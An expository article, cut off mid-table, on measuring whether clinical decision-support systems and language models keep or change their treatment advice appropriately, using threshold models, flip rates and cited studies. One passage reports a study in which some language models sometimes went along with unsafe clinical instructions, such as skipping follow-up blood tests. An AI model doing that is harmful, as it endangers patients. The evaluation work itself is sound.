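# Testing whether clinical decision-support recommendations stay stable when inputs or patient preferences change

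## What decision stability means and when advice should change

A clinical decision-support system is software that compares a patient's details with stored medical knowledge, or with patterns in earlier patients' records, and gives a clinician an assessment or a recommendation. Such software goes back to the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides these systems into those that run on written IF-THEN rules and those that rely on machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. Much of what they do is routine, such as flagging that two drugs interact or prompting a nurse to measure a patient's glucose. Large language models, which take a written account of the patient and answer in prose, are a newer candidate for tasks such as triage, which means sorting patients by how much care they need.

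Decision stability concerns how a system's recommendation responds when the case changes. The recommendation is the action the system advises (treat, test, refer or wait), not the risk estimate or the text behind it. A flip is a change from one recommended action to another. Some flips are what any good clinician would want and some are faults, so a count of flips means little until someone decides which changes to a case should alter the advice.

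Clinicians usually make the final decision, and United States law relies on that. It excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which. One condition, quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. The agency will also ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Clinician review helps when the basis for a recommendation is visibly bad. It helps much less with instability, because the clinician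 sees only one description of the patient and cannot tell whether different wording would have changed the advice unless someone runs both versions.

### Inputs, estimate and rule

Sutton and colleagues divide these systems into engineering components: a base of rules or algorithms, an engine that applies them to the patient's data, and a screen or message that delivers the output to the user. For studying stability, it is more useful to divide the system by where changes enter it, into the inputs, the estimate, and the rule that turns the estimate into a recommendation.

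The inputs are whatever the system receives about the patient, from age and laboratory values to free-text notes. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, also list patient preferences among the data that patient-centred systems use. Problems with inputs can spoil a recommendation even when the medical logic is sound. Sutton and colleagues describe a system meant to ensure vaccination for people who had lost their spleen. Its alert depended on the problem list, a summary section of the record, but 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry on that list.

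The estimate is the system's predicted probability that the patient has the condition, or will suffer the event that treatment would prevent. The rule converts that probability into a recommendation, most simply by recommending action when the probability exceeds a decision threshold. The rule depends on value judgements about how bad it is to leave a sick patient untreated and how bad it is to treat a healthy one unnecessarily.

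Separating the estimate from the decision rule lets an evaluator work out which of them should change in a given test. A new laboratory result should change only the estimate, while a change in how the patient feels about side effects should change only the rule. Rewriting a note without altering its facts should change neither. With a conventional risk model, the evaluator can check the estimate and the rule separately. A language model often gives advice without stating a probability or threshold, and the evaluator can then establish that the advice changed but not whether the change came from the estimate or the rule.

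### The treatment threshold

The standard rule comes from a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It starts from four situations, since a patient may or may not have the condition and may or may not be treated. Each situation gets a utility, a number for how good it is. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the definitions of benefit and harm. The benefit B is the utility of treating a patient with the condition minus the utility of not treating that patient. The harm H is the utility of not treating a patient without the condition minus the utility of treating that patient.

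If the probability of the condition is p, treatment brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p:

net value of treating = pB − (1 − p)H

Treatment is worth it when this is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule: treat when

p > H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic and colleagues write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so neither has to be measured on an absolute scale.

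The ratio can come from an ordinary question. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) ask how many men who may have aggressive prostate cancer a urologist would biopsy to find one such cancer. A urologist who answers "no more than 10" accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. Finding a cancer then counts nine times as much as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, and the threshold is 10%. The urologist in their example can imagine colleagues using a threshold of 6% or 7%, and older patients or people who dislike procedures preferring about 15%. So even one decision in one clinic has no single correct threshold.

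Clinicians often have options besides treating and waiting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for cases where a further test is available. Under their approach, clinicians withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. A system that uses these thresholds can flip between three actions.

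The rule also assumes that the utilities stay the same whatever p is, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show how wrong the threshold can be when they do not. Their example is rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, given to patients who have already had one. In the trial they use, 7.1% of untreated patients had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. They put the bleeding harm at 4.8%. If "disease" means the next clot, the calculation counts that clot twice, once as the probability and once as the outcome, and gives an absurd threshold of 83%. Counting it once gives 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. An evaluator who used the 83% threshold would mark nearly every sensible recommendation to treat as an error.

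### One patient, four outcomes

For a patient with B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The system estimates the risk at 12%, so the net value of treating is 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.20, in the same arbitrary units as B and H. The system therefore recommends treatment.

Now suppose a colleague rewrites the note to say that the patient "reports" chest pain instead of "complains of" it. The estimate falls to 8%, which is below the threshold, so the recommendation changes to no treatment. This change is unjustified because the clinical facts are the same. If 12% was the correct estimate, the patient loses the 0.20 benefit of treatment.

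Suppose instead that the note stays the same and a real test result lowers the risk to 8%. The net value of treating is now 0.08 × 9 − 0.92 × 1 = −0.20, so changing the recommendation to wait is correct. In both cases, the estimate fell from 12% to 8% and the recommendation changed from treat to wait. Only the reason for the change distinguishes the fault from the correct response, so an evaluator has to record what changed in the case as well as the resulting estimate and recommendation.

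A change in preferences can justify changing the recommendation even without new medical information. If a patient counts the harm of treatment double, H = 2 and the threshold rises to 2/11, about 18%. The estimate is still 12%, but treating now has a net value of 1.08 − 1.76 = −0.68, so the advice should change. A patient at 30%, however, is above both thresholds and should get the same recommendation with either set of preferences.

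There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the recommendation should have changed and whether it did. The system may correctly keep its recommendation. It may change the recommendation because new facts or preferences justify doing so (a warranted change), or because of something that should not affect the decision (an unwarranted change). Or it may keep the recommendation when new facts or preferences require a different one (a missed change). The table applies these outcomes to the patient at 12%. Its last column gives the regret, which is the expected value lost by following the system's recommendation instead of the best available one.

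| What changes | Best action now | Recommendation now | Outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Treat | Treat | Rightly kept | 0 |
| Wording only | Treat | Do not treat | Unwarranted change | 0.20 |
| Test result lowers risk to 8% | Do not treat | Do not treat | Warranted change | 0 |
| Test result lowers risk to 8% | Do not treat | Treat | Missed change | 0.20 |
| Patient counts harm double | Do not treat | Do not treat | Warranted change | 0 |
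| Patient counts harm double | Do not treat | Treat | Missed change | 0.68 |

The most serious error in the table is a recommendation that stayed the same when it should have changed. Its ranking is partly due to the particular numbers used, but it shows that failing to change can be a problem as well as instability.

The loss from an unwarranted flip grows with the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold, because the net value of treating equals (B + H) times that distance. With B = 9 and H = 1, a patient at 10.5% risk loses 0.05 from an unwarranted flip, while a patient at 30% loses 2.0. Recommendations flip most easily for patients near the threshold, who lose the least, so a count of flips alone does not separate near-ties from serious mistakes.

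### Why neither constancy nor responsiveness will do

An evaluation of decision stability needs cases where the advice should hold and cases where it should change, with separate results for each. A program that recommended treatment for every patient would be perfectly stable, but it would miss every change that a test result or preference called for. With two possible actions, a program that switched its advice whenever anything in the record differed would catch every warranted change, but it would also switch when someone retyped the notes without changing their meaning.

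Real systems show both faults. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models and physicians several versions of the same triage cases, changing the patient's gender or tone while aiming to keep the clinical situation the same. On the original versions, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual clinicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy dropped by 10 points when the patient's language was more colourful.

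Models can fail to change their recommendations when a patient's clinical details change. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) introduces ClinPivot, a benchmark that adds a constraint to a short invented case, such as an allergy or an interacting medicine, that may rule out the usual drug. Six large models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 93% and 96% on MedQA, a set of exam-style medical questions, but between 62% and 69% on ClinPivot.

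That gap includes errors other than missed changes. In some ClinPivot items the original drug remains correct despite a tempting alternative, so a wrong answer may be an unwarranted change. In others, a model may drop the forbidden drug but pick a different wrong one. Cho and colleagues used a narrower measure with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, testing how often it avoided the original drug once the new constraint had ruled it out. It did so about 41% of the time. Training on decision-style examples raised the figure to about 62%, so the model still failed to avoid the drug in more than a third of cases.

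Testing stability requires someone to judge which changes in advice are warranted, and that is harder than the worked patient example suggests. Because a rewrite might have accidentally changed the clinical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the four kinds of rewrite, while the physicians gained 0.8. They also acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not prove two descriptions clinically equivalent. Cho and colleagues take their answers from a database of relations between drugs and diseases, which anyone can inspect but which has gaps and outdated entries. Physician agreement seems the better standard for judging changes in wording, and a documented contraindication for changes in facts. The threshold rule can show when a change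 in preferences should change the advice, provided that someone has found out the patient's weights. Those weights vary widely. In the clot-prevention example, the range that Djulbegovic and colleagues take from earlier research moves the threshold from 0.3% to 5.9%.

### Why one accuracy score leaves the question open

A fixed test set contains each case once, so it cannot show whether a recommendation flips when the input changes. Comparing accuracy before and after the change can also miss flips. Suppose a system chooses between two actions for 100 patients and gets 90 right, then gets 90 right again after someone rewords all the notes. If the same 10 patients are wrong both times, nothing flipped, but if 10 different patients are wrong the second time, 20 recommendations flipped. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly reports that the average rate at which language models recommended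 treatment did not capture how inconsistent their recommendations were when gender and style changed.

Accuracy also implies a treatment threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed case the same weight. In the treatment rule, equal weights mean B = H, which sets the threshold at 50%, so the patient at 12% would never get treatment. In a clinic where 12% of patients have the condition, a program that always advised against treatment would be 88% accurate and completely stable. With B = 9 and H = 1, it would also be worse than treating everybody.

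The usual alternative is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a system ranks patients with the condition above patients without it, but ranking is not enough either. Multiplying every risk estimate by two-thirds leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Yet every estimate between 10% and 15% falls below a 10% threshold, which flips the recommendations for those patients. Calibration, the match between estimated risks and observed frequencies, keeps recommendations right. Flores and colleagues note that for a single threshold, the estimates only need to fall on the correct side of it. When patients' thresholds range from 10% to 18%, the estimates must be reliable across that whole range.

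So far, the evidence does not show that models with better scores are more stable. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compared 12 open models on the same clinical facts told in a clinical voice and in patients' own voices. The larger models were more accurate, but they did not lose detectably less accuracy when the voice changed. Stability under small changes to the input was also among the least tested of eight kinds of robustness in medical machine learning, according to a review cited in *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision-support systems before deployment.

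Evaluators test three kinds of change. The first is a change to a single patient's record: different wording, different clinical facts, or missing information. The second is distribution shift, a difference in patients, records or practices between a system's development and its clinical use. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) attribute this shift to changing patient populations, treatment protocols and ways of collecting data, and recommend testing a system on later years and other institutions before any clinical trial. The third is a change in the patient's preferences, expressed as weights that show how much the patient cares about one outcome relative to another. A recommendation that doesn't fit these preferences can be wrong for the patient even when the estimate behind it is correct.

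## Setting up the test and counting changed recommendations

The same procedure tests all three kinds of change. A perturbation is a deliberate, recorded change to a case, a dataset or a set of preferences, made to see how it affects the system's recommendations. The evaluator first fixes the list of actions, decides how to map free text onto it, chooses the cases and writes down whether and how the recommendation should change in each one. The evaluator then runs the system several times on the unchanged cases, runs it again with the perturbations applied, and compares the recommendations case by case.

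Before the first run, testers need to write down which recommendations they expect to change, because a changed recommendation tends to look reasonable once someone has read its explanation. Jo, Chong and colleagues reviewed language models' explanations in four cancer cases and found them fluent and framed in clinical terms whether or not the recommendation was correct (*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, 2026).

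### Turning free text into actions

Jo and colleagues used 107 cases that specialists at a Korean hospital had discussed at their conference on liver, pancreatic and bile-duct cancers. Four language models had to choose one of five actions: surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance or further evaluation. Many real plans combine several of these, so the researchers classified each plan, whether from the specialists or the models, by whichever treatment came first.

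A rule like this determines what counts as a flip. A model could recommend chemotherapy followed by surgery in one run and chemotherapy alone in the next without registering a flip, because both plans fall in the same category. Changing from chemotherapy followed by surgery to immediate surgery would count as a flip, although both plans aim at an operation. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, scored each answer at two levels: major components, meaning the main strategy, such as surgery or systemic therapy, and minor components, meaning details such as the order of treatments, their duration and the class of drug. An evaluator could use this scheme to report separate flip rates for the strategy and the details, which seems better than choosing one level.

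Some outputs contain no recommendation. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 short yes-or-no dilemmas to five models. They recorded refusals as non-answers, allowed no retries and never inferred a "yes" or "no" from the accompanying reasons. Krollmann and colleagues, who were measuring agreement with guidelines, instead counted a missing recommendation as a major deviation whenever the guideline made one. It makes most sense for a stability test to treat abstention (declining to recommend or asking for more information first) as its own action, so that a move from "treat" to "more information needed" counts as a flip. If the evaluator drops abstentions, a system that abstains on every hard case will look very stable.

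Readers who map text to actions make mistakes that look like flips. If a reader miscodes 2% of outputs at random, about 4% of stable yes-or-no cases will seem to flip, since an error in coding either version is enough. Two readers should therefore code the outputs independently, without knowing which version of the case each output came from.

### Choosing cases and setting the expected behaviour

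The choice of cases changes the flip rate even when the system stays the same. Jo and colleagues used every eligible case from a year of conferences. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 emergency physicians for diagnostically difficult cases and kept 54 of the 73 they received. They required that the cases not appear in public examination databases, because a model might have learned the answers there.

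Consecutive cases reflect the mix of patients a clinic would see, but few of them may lie near the decision threshold, where recommendations flip most often. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients are near the threshold and flip 30% of the time, while the rest flip 1% of the time. The clinic's flip rate is 3.9%. A test set with half its patients near the threshold would give 15.5% for the same system. The evaluator should include extra cases near the threshold, report them as a separate group, and weight each group by its share of the clinic's patients before quoting a rate for the clinic.

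For a risk model, "near" can mean a band of estimated risk, such as 8% to 12% around a threshold of 10%. A language model often gives no risk estimate, and the best substitute is probably how divided the clinicians are. Jo and colleagues had a record of this in the conference's confidence in its decisions, which was high in 88 cases, moderate in 12 and low in 7.

For each pair of versions, the evaluator records whether the recommendation should stay the same, should change to a named action, or could be either of two acceptable actions. The threshold rule gives the answer when a known risk or preference weight changes. Otherwise clinicians have to decide, preferably using written guidance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* describes a Mount Sinai test that compared ChatGPT Health's answers with physician consensus based on guidelines from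 56 medical societies. The researchers turned 60 scenarios into 960 interactions, 16 per scenario, by varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care.

Clinicians should label the cases separately before they discuss them. Mitsuyama and colleagues had three researchers independently rate each dilemma's difficulty, kept those ratings to measure agreement, and only then settled on a shared label. In Jo and colleagues' study, three surgeons judged together in one session whether the tumours were operable, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed.

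And clinicians do disagree. In Liu and colleagues' study, two emergency specialists scored 972 model answers on a scale from 3 to 15, and the limits within which about 95% of their differences should fall were 3.6 points either way. The researchers took the mean of the two scores. That works for scores, but there is no mean of surgery and chemotherapy. If discussion, a third clinician or a guideline doesn't settle the matter, the evaluator can mark the case "either acceptable". Such a case still counts towards the flip rate, but it stays out of the counts of unwarranted and missed changes. (A stricter option is a separate analysis, like the one Gourabathina and colleagues ran, of only the cases where the physicians' verdict held.)

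Excluding all disputed cases would be a mistake, because a system's advice is often most doubtful in those cases. In Jo and colleagues' data, the odds that all four models disagreed with the conference's decision were about ten times higher when the conference had low confidence. With only seven low-confidence cases, the 95% interval for that odds ratio runs from 1.5 to 69, so the direction of the association is more believable than its size.

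### Running unchanged cases first

Repeat-run variation is a change in the recommendation when the same system receives the same input again. A conventional risk model normally has none, because its formula gives the same output every time. A language model generates text by sampling from probabilities, so two runs can end in different recommendations.

Each repeat has to be independent of earlier ones. Jo and colleagues opened a new session for every query, with memory and personalisation switched off. Liu and colleagues left at least 24 hours between repeats and randomised the order of the cases. Evaluators can also lower the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, but setting it to zero does not always remove all variation. When Mitsuyama and colleagues did this, between 85% and 100% of cases got the same answer in all three runs, depending on the model. The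 test should use the same settings as the clinic. Jo and colleagues used the consumer interfaces, where users cannot set the temperature and where OpenAI's software chose which variant of GPT-5.2 answered each query.

A few repeat runs will often fail to show that a recommendation varies. If a system recommends treatment for a patient in 90% of runs, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and ten runs will all agree 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran six models three times on each of 54 cases, and 34 of the 324 combinations of case and model produced at least one dangerous answer. In 31 of those 34, only one or two of the three runs gave a dangerous answer. With 44 dangerous answers in total, a single run per case would on average have found a dangerous answer in about 15 of the 34 combinations.

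Testers then run the perturbed cases with the same settings and the same number of times as the originals. Alternating the two is a sensible precaution because a provider may update its model during the test, and testers could otherwise mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the perturbation.

### An audit of 200 cases

In a hypothetical test, a system recommends for or against treatment for each of 200 patients. The evaluator runs each case once as a reference, again unchanged, and a third time reworded with the same facts. The flip rate is the share of cases whose recommendation differs from the reference run. It is 12% (24 cases) for the reworded run and 5% (10 cases) for the unchanged run.

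Both figures carry sampling error. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that behaves well when the proportion is small, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives about 8% to 17% for rewording and about 3% to 9% for repetition.

The two intervals overlap slightly, but they don't account for the same patients appearing in both comparisons. Suppose that 4 cases flip both times. Then 20 flip only under rewording and 6 only under repetition. McNemar's test uses just those 26 cases and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least this unevenly if rewording had no effect beyond repetition, which is about 1 time in 100. Rewording adds an estimated 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction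 Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* used the same test to compare how often different chatbots gave unsafe advice.

These calculations assume 200 unrelated cases. Many test sets contain several versions of a few stories, and the recommendations for versions of one story tend to change together. With 50 stories in four versions each, and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 200 comparisons provide about as much information as 80 independent ones, so the interval around 12% widens to about 7% to 21%. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a study of advice on abnormal cervical screening results, adjusts its intervals for this reason.

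If 12 of the 24 flips go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but all 24 are still unwarranted changes. Similar overall performance across repeated runs can also hide flips. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model sorted 408 items from knee-replacement cases three times with similar overall performance, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of the items.

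The direction of the flips matters too. If 18 go from "treat" to "do not treat" and 6 go the other way, rewording lowers the number of patients recommended for treatment by 12. If the system originally recommended treatment for 80 patients and no treatment for 120, the chance of losing a recommendation to treat is 22.5% (18/80) and the chance of gaining one is 5% (6/120), compared with an overall flip rate of 12%. With more than two actions, the evaluator needs a full table of original against new recommendations, since a flip from surgery to further tests differs from a flip from surgery to no treatment.

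### Measures for many runs

When a system has run many times on one patient, comparing each run with the first makes the result depend on whether the first was typical. The pairwise flip rate avoids this by comparing every run with every other. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define it, under the name "empirical decision flip rate", as the share of distinct pairs that disagree. With B runs and a yes-or-no decision, if k runs recommend treatment, then

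pairwise flip rate = k(B − k) / [B(B − 1)/2]

Suppose a developer trains the same model 100 times, and 90 versions recommend treatment for a patient while 10 do not. Of the 4,950 pairs of versions, 90 × 10 = 900 disagree, so the disagreement rate is 18%. This number is easy to misread because it is almost twice the 10% of versions that do not recommend treatment. An even split gives 2,500 disagreeing pairs, or 51%, so for a yes-or-no decision a rate of 40% is already close to the worst possible. The rate also does not show which action most versions recommended or whether that action was right.

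Repeated runs on each version of a case let us compare the effect of rewording with the variation from repetition alone. Let q be the probability that a run on the original case recommends treatment, and r the probability that a run on the perturbed case does. A run on one version disagrees with a run on the other with probability q(1 − r) + r(1 − q). Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and two on the perturbed version with probability 2r(1 − r). Subtracting the average of the last two probabilities from the first leaves (q − r)².

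If rewording a case lowers the chance of a recommendation to treat from 90% to 70%, two runs on different versions disagree 34% of the time, while two runs on the same version disagree 30% of the time on average. The 20-point shift adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement, so the shift itself is worth reporting alongside the flip rate when there are enough runs per case to estimate it.

Decision entropy measures how widely the recommendations spread over the available actions. If p is the share of runs that recommend a given action, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the actions. It is 0 when every run gives the same recommendation, 0.47 bits for a 90 to 10 split and 1 bit for an even split between two actions. Its advantage appears with three or more actions, where it also reflects how the minority recommendations are divided. If 80 runs recommend treatment and 20 recommend waiting,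 entropy is 0.72 bits, but it rises to 0.92 if the other 20 are split equally between waiting and testing. Entropy ignores which actions are involved, so an even split between two similar drugs scores the same as one between surgery and discharge. A system that always gives the same wrong advice scores 0. With three runs and two actions, entropy can only be 0 or 0.92, which is too coarse to be much use.

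Rank correlation applies to the estimates behind the recommendations. The evaluator orders the patients by estimated risk in two runs and measures how well the orders match, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a patient's two ranks and n is the number of patients. Like the AUC, it does not detect flips that leave the patients' order intact. It can also fall when nothing flips. Suppose the threshold is 10% and five patients have estimated risks of 4%, 8%, 11%, 13% and 30%. If a second run gives them 8%, 4%, 30%, 13% and 11%, the correlation is only 0.5, but every recommendation stays the same.

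Ranking matters most when a clinic has a fixed number of places, say for the 20 patients at highest risk, because whether a patient gets one then depends on everyone else's estimate. Miller and Blume cite earlier research in which repeatedly training a deep-learning model on the same data noticeably changed the order of the high-risk patients. There is usually nothing to rank when a language model offers only advice.

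None of these measures records what a flip costs the patient, which is what regret is for.

### Flips from retraining a risk model

A risk model may give the same advice each time it is run on the same patient, but that advice can still depend on chance, because retraining might have produced a different model. To measure how much, Miller and Blume trained each type of model 100 times and applied every version to the same 10,000 test patients. In one condition, each round of training used a fresh sample of 500 or 5,000 cases. In the other, the training data stayed the same and only the random seed changed. The seed is a number that sets the random choices made in training, such as a neural network's starting values and the order in which it processes the data.

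Their first dataset was simulated, so they knew every patient's true risk. It had five predictors, two of them pure noise, and a decision threshold of about 0.53. The models performed similarly by the usual standards. With fresh samples of 500 cases, average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%. The table gives the pairwise flip rates for patients close to the threshold. Each cell shows two averages, one for true risks of 0.4 to 0.5 and one for 0.5 to 0.6, listed from lower to higher flip rate.

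| Model | New data, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed only, 500 cases | New seed only, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic regression | 30.4–31.3% | 10.4–11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression with random-order training | 27.5–28.5% | 13.0–14.2% | 5.9–6.2% | 10.1–13.4% |
| Logistic regression with added polynomial terms | 38.1–39.0% | 16.8–18.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 36.1–36.9% | 14.0–14.9% | 7.6–9.9% | 5.0–7.9% |
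| Neural network, two hidden layers | 39.8–40.4% | 15.5–17.3% | 6.2–8.3% | 6.9–11.1% |

For patients near the threshold, two equally accurate versions of the two-layer network, each trained on its own 500 cases, disagreed about 40% of the time. Standard logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the predictors, had a lower but still high rate of about 31%. Disagreement fell quickly away from the threshold. At true risks of 0.3 to 0.4, the rates were 12.7% for the two-layer network and 2.6% for standard logistic regression, and at 0.2 to 0.3 they were 2.2% and zero.

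Miller and Blume conclude that neural networks are much less stable than logistic regression, and that changing the seed alone can cause about as much variation as replacing the training data. The flip rates support a weaker version of both claims. With new data, logistic regression with polynomial terms flipped about as often as the two-layer network, even though it has 21 adjustable numbers and the network has 33,841, so the instability isn't limited to neural networks. With 500 training cases, a new seed flipped 6% to 8% of the two-layer network's decisions near the threshold, compared with 40% for new data. The gap was much narrower with 5,000 cases, mainly because the extra cases reduced the flips from new data but not those from the seed. Logistic regression also became sensitive to the seed once its training used random order, which suggests that the training method contributes to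 the instability as much as the type of model does.

Miller and Blume's second dataset came from real patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. The models had to predict death within 30 days, which occurred in 7% of patients, and the decision threshold was also about 7%. The neural networks' estimates again varied more than those of logistic regression, but much of the variation was among patients at high risk. A patient whose estimate moves between 30% and 50% stays above the 7% threshold, so the recommendation doesn't change. Miller and Blume plot the GUSTO-I flip rates but don't tabulate them, so the exact figures above are all for simulated patients.

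To separate the two effects, they also measure the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's estimates. For simulated patients with a true risk of 0.4 to 0.5, and new samples of 500 cases, the range was 26 percentage points wide for standard logistic regression and 49 for the two-layer network.

Patients encounter retraining flips only when a hospital updates its model or when two hospitals train the same design separately. Counting these flips also shows how much a recommendation near the threshold depends on chance in a single training run. The developer is best placed to run this test because it requires training the model many times.

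### How much language models vary on repetition

A language model may answer the same question differently on the same afternoon, so the variation can reach the patient directly. Jo and colleagues submitted each of their 107 cancer cases four times to each model. They counted how often the second, third and fourth answers differed from the first, and called the average the discordance rate. They also calculated agreement across all six possible pairs of answers, and Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (P − E)/(1 − E), where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

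| Model | Discordance with first answer | Pairwise flip rate | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 12.9% | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 25.5% | 0.535 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 26.0% | 0.572 |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 32.2% | 0.430 |

Gemini 3 Pro is the most stable model on every measure, and GPT-4o is the least stable. The order of the other two depends on the measure. GPT-5.2 looks clearly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 by discordance with the first answer, about equal by pairwise flips, and slightly worse by kappa.

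An odd first answer can produce such gaps. If a model recommends surgery and then chemotherapy three times, all three later answers differ from the first and discordance is 100%. If the surgery answer comes second instead, discordance is 33%. The pairwise flip rate is 50% either way. Kappa differs for another reason, which is that it corrects for chance agreement. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 45% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5.2's answers must have been more concentrated in one category, which makes agreement more likely. The pairwise flip rate seems the best headline figure, with kappa reported beside it when most answers recommend the same action.

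Other studies report the share of cases in which all runs agreed. That share falls as the number of runs grows, so the raw percentages are not comparable, but converting them to pairwise flip rates helps. Krollmann and colleagues ran 30 cases three times against each of three sets of guidelines, using GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found complete agreement in 61 of 90 combinations, or 67.8%. The pairwise rate is between 21% and 32%, depending on whether the other 29 split two against one or three ways. This is close to the rates for the less stable models in Jo and colleagues' study. For the yes-or-no ethics dilemmas of Mitsuyama and colleagues, the pairwise rate ranges from 0% to 10%. Those dilemmas had a median length of 18 words and only two possible answers, which may account for much of the difference. The small Llama-3-8B model had a rate of 0%, but it answered "yes" in only 17% of runs, compared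 with 39% to 44% for the other four models. The dilemmas had no reference answers, so we can't tell whether its perfectly stable answers were right.

A second Mount Sinai study, in *Communications Medicine*, had the most repeats. It tested whether 20 language models would go along with unsafe instructions, such as skipping follow-up blood tests to save work. According to a news report in Market Business News, 80.4% of matched groups of ten runs stayed in one response category, and some of the others switched between safe and potentially harmful categories. A group counts as mixed if even one of its ten runs differs, so the remaining 19.6% is not the share of answers that flipped. The pairwise flip rate (how often two runs from the same group disagree) would be about 4% if every mixed group split nine to one, and about 11% if every one split evenly between two categories.

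It may not measure the effect of repetition alone either. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that the researchers ran each combination ten times and randomised the order of the answer options. If the order changed within a group of ten runs, the shuffling may have caused some of the switching, and that part would be a perturbation effect.

When repeated answers vary, testers have to decide which one counts as the system's recommendation. Jo and colleagues compared the models with the specialists' decisions twice, using first answers and then the most frequent of the four. On first answers, GPT-4o agreed most often with the specialists (72.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least (48.6%). On most frequent answers, Gemini 3 Pro agreed most often (74.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 66.3%, although this comparison excludes the 5 to 10 cases per model that had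 no single most frequent answer. A clinician who asks once sees only a first answer, so a test that reports only the most frequent answer will overstate the consistency that clinicians experience. A hospital could build a majority vote into the product, but Krollmann and colleagues warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a clinically plausible minority recommendation that a real tumour board would have discussed.

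## Changing the wording or the clinical facts of a case

The smallest perturbation changes one detail of one patient's case. The evaluator takes a case with a settled recommendation and makes two edited copies. The first changes only how the case is written, such as its tone or whether a temperature is given in Fahrenheit or Celsius, so the recommendation should stay the same. The second adds a clinical fact that should change the recommendation, such as an allergy to the recommended drug or a symptom that calls for urgent care. The system passes only if it keeps its recommendation for the first copy and gives the correct new one for the second.

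Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted this design from software engineering to language programs in 2020 with CheckList, a method for finding faults that accuracy scores miss. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, swapping one city's name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in one direction, so adding an insult to the tweet should never make the program rate it as more positive. Medicine usually needs a stricter directional test. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, the system should recommend one of the other drugs that are right for that patient, not just become less likely to recommend penicillin.

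### Choosing the edits

Suppose the original case is an adult man with a confirmed streptococcal throat infection, and the settled recommendation is amoxicillin, a form of penicillin. Before running anything, the evaluator could write down these expectations:

| Edit | Expected recommendation | If the system gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Reports" a sore throat instead of "complains of" one | Amoxicillin | Unwarranted change |
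| Temperature of 101.3 °F instead of 38.5 °C | Amoxicillin | Unwarranted change |
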